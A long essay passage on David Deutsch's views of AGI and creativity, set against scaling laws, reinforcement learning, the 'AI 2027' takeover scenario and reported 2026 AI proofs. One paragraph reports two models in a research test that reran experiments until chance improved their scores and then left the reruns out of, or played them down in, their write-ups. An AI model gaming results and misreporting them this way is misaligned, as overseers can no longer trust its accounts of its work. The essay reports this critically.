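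If Deutsch is right, nobody could give an AGI good values that were guaranteed to last. *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), an interview with Deutsch by two admirers, the entrepreneur Naval Ravikant and the podcaster Brett Hall, has a section headed "Proving Something About AGI is Inherently Impossible". That is too strong if it means that nothing at all can be proved about an AGI. An engineer could prove, without predicting any of its thoughts, that an AGI will not use more memory than its computer has or send a message through a cable that doesn't exist. But Deutsch would regard permanently confining an AGI as imprisonment, and he expects it to find a way out.

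Deutsch accepts that free AGIs could be "very dangerous—exactly as humans are", but he argues that open societies already know how to live with creative people, through what Popper called traditions of criticism. He told Walker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He told Ferriss that the way to stop a child from becoming a new Hitler is to explain why Hitler's ideas were bad, and he finds it perverse to think that an AGI would need to be crippled instead.

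This is less reassuring for AGIs than for children. Plenty of people explained what was wrong with Hitler's ideas at the time, but it took the greater combined strength of other people to stop him. An AGI might also be able to copy itself. Deutsch argues that a copy would need a share of the original's hardware, leaving the original with less, and that courts could fine a criminal AGI or treat it like a gangster who sends minions to take the blame. This answers the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had suggested that nobody could punish an AGI. But Deutsch's figure for children counts people who grow up separately, and a million copies of one AGI would start with the same bad idea.

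Speed is another difference. If an AGI thought a million times as fast as a person, it would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds. In February 2026 Reuben Adams, who was puzzled by Deutsch's views on AI risk, asked him whether faster AIs could outcompete people and whether augmented people would keep up (Audible's *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*). Deutsch had already answered in the 2019 essay that the same technology will speed up human thought. That would help only if it reached human brains about as soon as it reached AGIs, and moving a program to a faster computer is much easier than speeding up a brain. His better argument against a sudden runaway is that an AGI would have to do experiments to improve its own hardware, and these take time however fast it thinks.

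All this concerns AGIs, which Deutsch didn't expect for a very long time. He told Walker that an AGI safety researcher was like a "starship safety researcher", because nobody knows what technology AGIs or starships will use. He considers the safety of present AI an ordinary engineering matter, like that of driverless cars. The comparison with starships holds only if his 2012 argument is right and AGI will not come from anything like present methods. Even if it is right, a program might do great harm without being able to create explanations. Deutsch's case for disobedience would not apply to that program, because by his own account constraining it wrongs nobody.

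### Universal explainers and Patel's objections

Deutsch also believes that no AGI could have ideas that people are unable to understand. He argues that, because computation is universal, the hardware of brains and AGIs can differ only in speed and memory, which technology can make up. As for software, he thinks people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that anyone can. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas are as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch considers this a bad explanation because one could say the same of any unsolved problem.

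The hardware half of the argument proves less than it seems to. In the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one contributor points out that a child in kindergarten could learn the few symbol manipulations that make up every computation. With enough patience, the child could carry out any computation without knowing what it was for. The argument therefore depends on the claim about software, and Deutsch's evidence for that is mostly that people have kept solving problems that once looked hopeless.

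The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed this claim in a January 2022 essay, "Contra David Deutsch on AI". According to the summary in his *Essays*, the hypothesis is wrong "because it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". He pressed Deutsch on both points in the interview.

He started with a literacy survey in which between 21% and 24% of American adults couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing if everyone is a universal explainer. Deutsch said that they could have learned to, except those with brain damage. He compared them to Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, although nothing in his brain prevents him. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

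Patel then brought up identical twins who grow up in different families, whose IQ scores, he said, have a correlation of about 0.8. In the simplest model, a score is the sum of a genetic part *G*, which the twins share, and an independent environmental part *E*. The correlation is then

Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)),

so 0.8 would mean that genes account for 80% of the variation. Deutsch objected that the figure says nothing about how genes have this effect. Perhaps they give both twins some feature of appearance, and adults unconsciously treat children who have it differently between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. He is right that the model can't exclude this. But nobody has identified the feature, and one could change the ages or the kind of treatment without affecting the story at all. By Deutsch's own standard it is a bad explanation.

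Still, the twins don't refute universality. Genes could affect how fast people think, how much they can hold in mind at once, or what interests them, while leaving everyone able to understand quantum computing eventually, though that may take longer than a lifetime. If modest differences of this kind separate Deutsch from most other people, much larger ones could put an AGI far ahead of everyone, even if people could in principle think anything it could.

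Patel's animal example was a cat that wants to get through a door, so it climbs onto a counter and jumps on the handle, without having seen another cat do so. This looks like a conjecture and a test. Deutsch replied that genes contain sophisticated programs for dealing with new surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has never seen that arrangement of trees, and a program for jumping onto branches might also work on door handles. He said that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making things worse for a moment to get out.

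This explanation is sometimes right. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a piece of wire into a hook to reach some food. It looked like an invention until biologists found that wild crows of her species often bend twigs. But Deutsch also argued that the wolf isn't creative because the same program would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. That can't be what separates the wolf from a creative mind, since he allows in the 2019 essay that an AGI could be deterministic too.

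Patel's last example, AlphaZero, is the most relevant to the dispute about machine learning. In 2017 DeepMind gave this program the rules of chess but no human games. Its network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The program uses these estimates to search ahead as it plays against itself, then adjusts the network to better match the results of the searches and the games. Within hours it was playing better than Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. This fits Deutsch's account of progress in chess very well, because AlphaZero's search is extremely selective. But the program learned from its own games, not from its programmers, which moves to examine.

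Patel asked whether a similar network could learn from financial history how to make a fortune. Deutsch thought something like this was possible in chess but not in the economy. A program that found complicated trades might make money, but the valuable idea would be its inventor's, just as the value of the paperclip came from the person who thought of it. He argued that most economic value comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that a smartphone would be good to have when most people thought it wouldn't work. Deutsch said no AI short of an AGI could have had that idea.

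This prediction would be hard to test. If a program came up with the next smartphone, Deutsch could say that it was an AGI, or that the idea had been its programmer's. AlphaZero makes the second reply less convincing. Its programmers had a good idea about how to learn chess, but they couldn't have found most of its moves themselves. Crediting them with those moves would be like crediting a good physics teacher with a pupil's later discoveries.

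### ChatGPT, AlphaGo and theorem proving

Deutsch told Walker that he liked ChatGPT and didn't want to lose it just because somebody thought it would kill us, but that it wasn't creative. Pinker thought it was "pretty creative" and mentioned a poem about electrons that Deutsch had reproduced on his own website. Deutsch answered that even a calculator can produce a number that nobody has seen before. Multiplying almost any two random 20-digit numbers will do this, so novelty isn't enough for creativity. But a good poem has more than novelty, and the calculator example doesn't show whether its other qualities came from ChatGPT or from the poems it learned from.

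Two other Popperians, Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, host the podcast *Increments*, where they are working through one of Popper's books. In January 2024 they discussed with Bruce Nielson, the host of another podcast, whether AlphaGo is creative and whether proving theorems counts as creativity, according to the show notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast Increments*. Popper's philosophy can support either answer.

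In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that its own network estimated a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Commentators first thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Deutsch defines knowledge as information with causal power, which includes the information in genes, and the numbers in AlphaGo's network also fit that definition. If trial and the elimination of error are what matter, AlphaGo created knowledge much as evolution does. But it had no explanation of why the move was good, so it was not creative in the sense of creating explanations.

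Theorem proving is harder to classify, since a good proof often does explain why a theorem is true. Deutsch's essay suggests that a program that only proves statements people give it would not count as creative, because a creative mind chooses and changes its own objectives. But people also work on problems that others have set. Andrew Wiles spent years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which was posed more than three centuries earlier. Deutsch could say that Wiles was free to give it up and work on something better. But then Wiles's creativity would depend partly on what he might have done instead, which nobody can tell from the proof.

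Chugg has also called neural networks "universal function approximators", as quoted in The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights*. This means that for any function there is a network that approximates it. For a continuous curve, one unit of a network can produce something close to a step, the difference between two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights will trace the curve. With more inputs, the number of bumps needed grows very quickly. A picture of 784 pixels, each black or white, has 2<sup>784</sup>, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, possible versions, and a network that needed a bump for each would be impossible to build.

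So the theorem, like the universality of computation, shows that something exists but doesn't help anyone find it. The Deep Dish adds that it isn't fundamentally impossible for a smashed coffee cup to reassemble itself either, and says that appeals to reinforcement learning (training by reward) sound more like magic than like an argument that AGI is near. Yet training often finds good networks of a practical size, while smashed cups never reassemble themselves, so the comparison doesn't settle how far training can go.

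### The dispute over "AI 2027"

In April 2025 a group called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Hall responded with a long series of videos. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows many of his examples. Its author had considered AI the greatest threat to humanity for about a decade, until Deutsch's work changed their mind. (When a reader remarked that the post seemed heavily LLM-assisted, the author agreed, but said that the ideas were their own.)

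The post's main argument against the scenario is Popper's claim that forecasting the growth of knowledge is impossible in principle, because anyone who could predict a future idea would already have it. The premise is right, but it only rules out predicting the content of discoveries, and "AI 2027" mostly predicts what machines will be able to do and when. For decades engineers correctly expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling about every two years, without knowing which inventions would make that happen. Forecasting from such a trend is possible, though risky, because the trend can stop at any time.

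Deutsch is less strict than his follower here. He told Walker that he would rather bet on explanations than on trends, but that in some cases extrapolating a trend is itself a kind of explanatory knowledge. Popperians had already clashed over prediction by December 2023, when Chugg and Masrani talked, in what their show notes call "admittedly frustrated tones", about a failed exchange of blog posts on the subject between Masrani and Hall. The convert's post also contains forecasts, such as that AI will not cause long-term unemployment. If the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, nobody can rule out that the breakthrough AGI needs will come next year, perhaps from somebody training a language model.

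The post also compares the hope that larger models will become minds with the old belief that maggots come from meat. It argues that language models only remix what they have read, while Darwin did not derive evolution from measurements of beaks. It adds that if exposure to data could produce such ideas, we would already have a method for making Einsteins. But some children become great physicists even though we have no method for making them into Einsteins, so the lack of a method does not rule out that exposure to data could produce such ideas.

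The convert thinks the people behind "AI 2027" are sincere, whereas Hall considers them cynical. The convert's larger disagreement is with Deutsch, about morality. The convert argues that a mind that surpassed us intellectually should also surpass us morally, because it would understand why murder is wrong. Deutsch hopes that AGIs will correct our moral mistakes, but he also told Ferriss that there is no upper bound on how many mistakes they could make. Deutsch's view is more consistent with Popper, who thought that nothing guarantees progress, and it gives people more reason to worry.

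## The case for scale and the evidence from language models, 2019 to 2026

While Deutsch was arguing that machine learning led away from AGI, many of its practitioners were coming to the opposite view. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, stated it in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who had tried to give chess programs a human understanding of the game were dismayed when massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat those built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

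Neither Sutton nor Deutsch wants to fill a program with human discoveries, and Sutton hopes for agents that can "discover like we can". But Sutton thinks that search and learning will produce such agents, and that researchers go wrong when they build in their own ideas of how they think. His examples can't settle whether search and learning are enough, because each is a task with a clear score, such as a won game or a correct transcript. They do show that the ideas that worked in AI were seldom about how people think.

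### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on the benefits of scale. They trained networks of many sizes to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text. They measured each network's loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. When they used the computation *C* as efficiently as possible, the loss followed

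*L* = (*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.05</sup>,

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. If it was 3, meaning that the right token typically got a probability of about 5%, it is now 2.67, and the probability is about 7%. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much computation.

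These returns were poor but regular. The relation held as computation grew about 100-million-fold, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A company could therefore estimate how well a huge network would predict text before paying to train it.

In Popperian terms, these scaling laws are predictions without explanation. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and they warned that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They also knew that the trend had to level off eventually, because even an ideal reader can't fully predict what people will write.

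Their caution turned out to be justified. The laws implied that someone with ten times the computation should make the network about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text, advice that, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), led to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a different formula,

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>,

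where *N* is the size of the network and *D* the amount of text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that *E* is the loss of an ideal model, which no amount of scaling can reduce. The DeepMind group concluded that size and text should grow about equally, so the largest models of the time had read far too little. The earlier recipe was wrong, but the broader forecast that more computation would keep lowering the loss was right.

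A lower loss matters mainly if it brings new abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that the claim about loss is falsifiable but the claim that new abilities will emerge is not, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. This is a fair Popperian objection, but it also applies to Deutsch, who doesn't specify what a program built without a theory of creativity will never do, apart from creating explanations.

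### Why predicting text might require understanding

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was over 100 times the size of its predecessor but similar in design. Given a few examples, it could do arithmetic or unscramble anagrams, although nobody had trained it specifically for either. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen took this as evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once engineers have a suitable architecture, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on large amounts of varied data.

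Branwen's argument starts with an untrained model, which needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning that *e* is common and *z* is rare reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, but people manage about 0.7. The remaining reductions are tiny and hard to achieve. A model that guesses at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she" uses one extra bit, or 0.014 bits per character in a 73-character sentence. Learning that ice cream won't melt in a freezer, or that a dead character can't speak, reduces the average even less. Branwen argues that a model can make these last reductions only by learning about causes, logic and what people want.

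The model could memorise every sum instead, but this soon becomes impractical. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> ways to add two ten-digit numbers. A large network might store the first list but not the second, so with enough varied examples the most efficient way to predict sums is to add. Branwen admits that the general argument had always felt "too much like a magic trick", since learning logic this way might have needed more text than exists. GPT-3 made it much more believable, but Branwen still answered "I don't know" to the question of what even larger models would learn.

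Deutsch would say that prediction isn't the point of knowledge. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle could tell engineers that the ship would explode on take-off, but not how to prevent the explosion. To prevent it, the engineers would have to understand what was wrong with the design.

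This example works less well against a program that predicts text, because people write explanations. Given the opening of an accident report, an ideal predictor would supply the explanation an engineer would have written next. But it would also reproduce the engineer's mistakes, so perfect prediction does not by itself take a program beyond what people know. In 1900 astronomers could not explain why Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and some suspected unseen matter near the Sun. A perfect predictor of their writing would have suggested unseen matter too.

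### What reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning gave engineers a way past this limit, because it can train a model without showing it any solutions. In a simple version, the model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem and a program checks the answers. If 4 are correct, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes each correct solution more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each incorrect one less likely, with a weight of 0.25. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

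This is closer to conjecture and criticism than imitation is, since the model makes varied attempts and the checker rejects the errors. But if all 16 attempts fail, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model also cannot change what the checker rewards, so Deutsch's objection to training towards a fixed, testable objective applies here as much as it did to chess.

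Even so, this history supports the main rebuttal to "Creative Blocks". Deutsch held that a theory of how minds create explanations must come first, but engineers have built systems that write essays and prove theorems without a theory of how people do either. They don't fully understand their own methods, much as Newcomen built a working steam engine before there was a theory of thermodynamics. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's account of training models, describes much of the craft as tacit knowledge that practitioners can use but can't explain well in theory.

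Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claims in a passage quoted in notes on *The Intelligence Age* that deep learning can learn any distribution of data, "or really, the underlying 'rules'" behind it. This claim is hasty, because many rules fit any finite set of data, and a network may learn one that fails on other data.

Deutsch could also correctly point out that more computing power was never enough, because people had to invent the transformer, the design behind most of these models, and work out how to reward reasoning. But they were inventing ways to train networks, and none of them had a theory of creativity. A stronger reply would be that writing and proving are not the ability he meant. That reply depends on whether the systems create explanations when they write and prove things.

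### Altman's question

In September 2025 Deutsch said what would persuade him, during an event in Berlin where Altman was on stage. According to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, the publisher Mathias Döpfner asked Altman about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum theory. The model could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had thought about and why it chose them, but it still looked like a language model. Altman was in effect asking whether this would be AGI, and SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes."

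To Deutsch, the story behind a theory matters as much as the theory itself. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He thinks that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, and that science begins with seeing a problem. A program that solved quantum gravity on request, with no reasons of its own for caring about it, would presumably not qualify as a general intelligence.

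Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that such a program might be good at nothing else. This shouldn't trouble Deutsch, who thinks that anything that can create explanations can in principle understand everything. A more serious difficulty is that language models are good at telling stories, so GPT-8 could write a convincing account of its discovery even if none of it had happened. Someone would have to check the account against records of what it actually did.

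Deutsch's answer also makes his 2012 argument testable. If a language model passed before anyone had explained creativity, that would refute his claim that the theory must come first. He didn't say that he expected one to pass.

### The proofs of 2026

No model has met Altman's condition, but the models improved very quickly in mathematics. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. By August OpenAI's model Astra had solved ten major open problems, though *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* also quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown saying the company had tried others without success.

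On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which was unprecedented in the history of science.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may be the best evidence of invention. The conjecture concerns networks of points in which each point needs one of many colours, and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find one by trying each colour for a single point and following the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that when the best colouring breaks a few rules, it is NP-hard even to tell the network from one where every colouring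 breaks nearly all the rules. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her first reactions to the proof. She wrote that it introduces "a completely new bizarre code", different from the "long code" and "short code" that specialists already knew. A code here is a redundant way of writing information so that errors can be detected. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI.

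This is hard to dismiss as a remix of existing proofs, but the proof may not be an explanation. When Aaronson wrote, almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs, although Lean, a proof checker, had verified versions of some of them. A correct proof needn't show *why* a theorem is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians still wanted an explanation.

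A proof is more likely to be explanatory if people can use its ideas elsewhere. This is a better test than Deutsch's criterion that good explanations are hard to vary, because almost any change to a formal proof will break it, even a proof of thousands of dull cases. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could do many new things with them. If so, the models have produced at least the material of explanations. They can also do some of the explaining. When Moshkovitz asked Astra what the new code was supposed to achieve, it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper.

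In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), another mathematician, Roman Sauer, says he found one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer thought the two problems could hardly be less alike, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". The model may have borrowed the trick from him, but he also mentions the common view that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

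The models do worse by the standard that Deutsch gave Altman. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model, which produced results on 372 of them, or about 9%. People had chosen these problems, many of them decades earlier. Still, anyone who works on a large problem has to think of smaller ones along the way, and probably no one asked the model for a new kind of code, so it may have chosen some of the smaller problems itself. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, which leaves Deutsch without the story behind the rest.

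### From proofs to new theories

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a checker can reject a wrong proof quickly and never accepts one by luck. Research that depends on experiments is slower and noisier. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. Epoch compared their results with a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen that method.

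GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, although both had identified that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. This is a good reason to check a model's account of its own discoveries.

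The comparison is a little unfair as a test of creativity, because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked. Most ideas don't, and a good researcher with the same budget might also have failed. Newer models that had apparently memorized the human method still couldn't match it, so some of the difficulty was in carrying out the research, not thinking of the idea.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness. Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions is a small sample, and any such finding may date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

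Finding a new physical theory would be a harder test, as the history of Mercury's orbit shows. The orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 + δ instead of 2, which would turn the orbit by an extra πδ radians per revolution. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions a century, so δ = 0.00000016 gives the extra 43 seconds. Hall's proposal matched the orbit without explaining it, and it later turned out to give the wrong motion for the Moon. A program rewarded only for matching Mercury's orbit might well have stopped there. Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, gives the 43 seconds without an adjustable constant.

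The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Such a test would meet Deutsch's worry that a program's answers may already have been in its input. Many of the necessary ideas were available by then. Einstein had noticed that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Nobody had yet conjectured that gravity *is* the curvature of space and time.

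Skill at proofs would help with part of this. After Einstein had the idea of curvature, he took about three years to find the right equations. They had to conserve energy, take the same form in all coordinates and agree with Newton where gravity is weak, and these requirements leave few candidates. Today's models would probably find the equations quickly, but it is much less clear that they would have thought of curvature.

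The wording of the question would matter too. Norbert Wiener, whom *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes, thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to solving it. Asking for a better theory of gravity would give the system that advantage, whereas Deutsch would want it to notice the problem itself. If the system failed, it might simply be because people had written far less by 1911 than a modern model is trained on.
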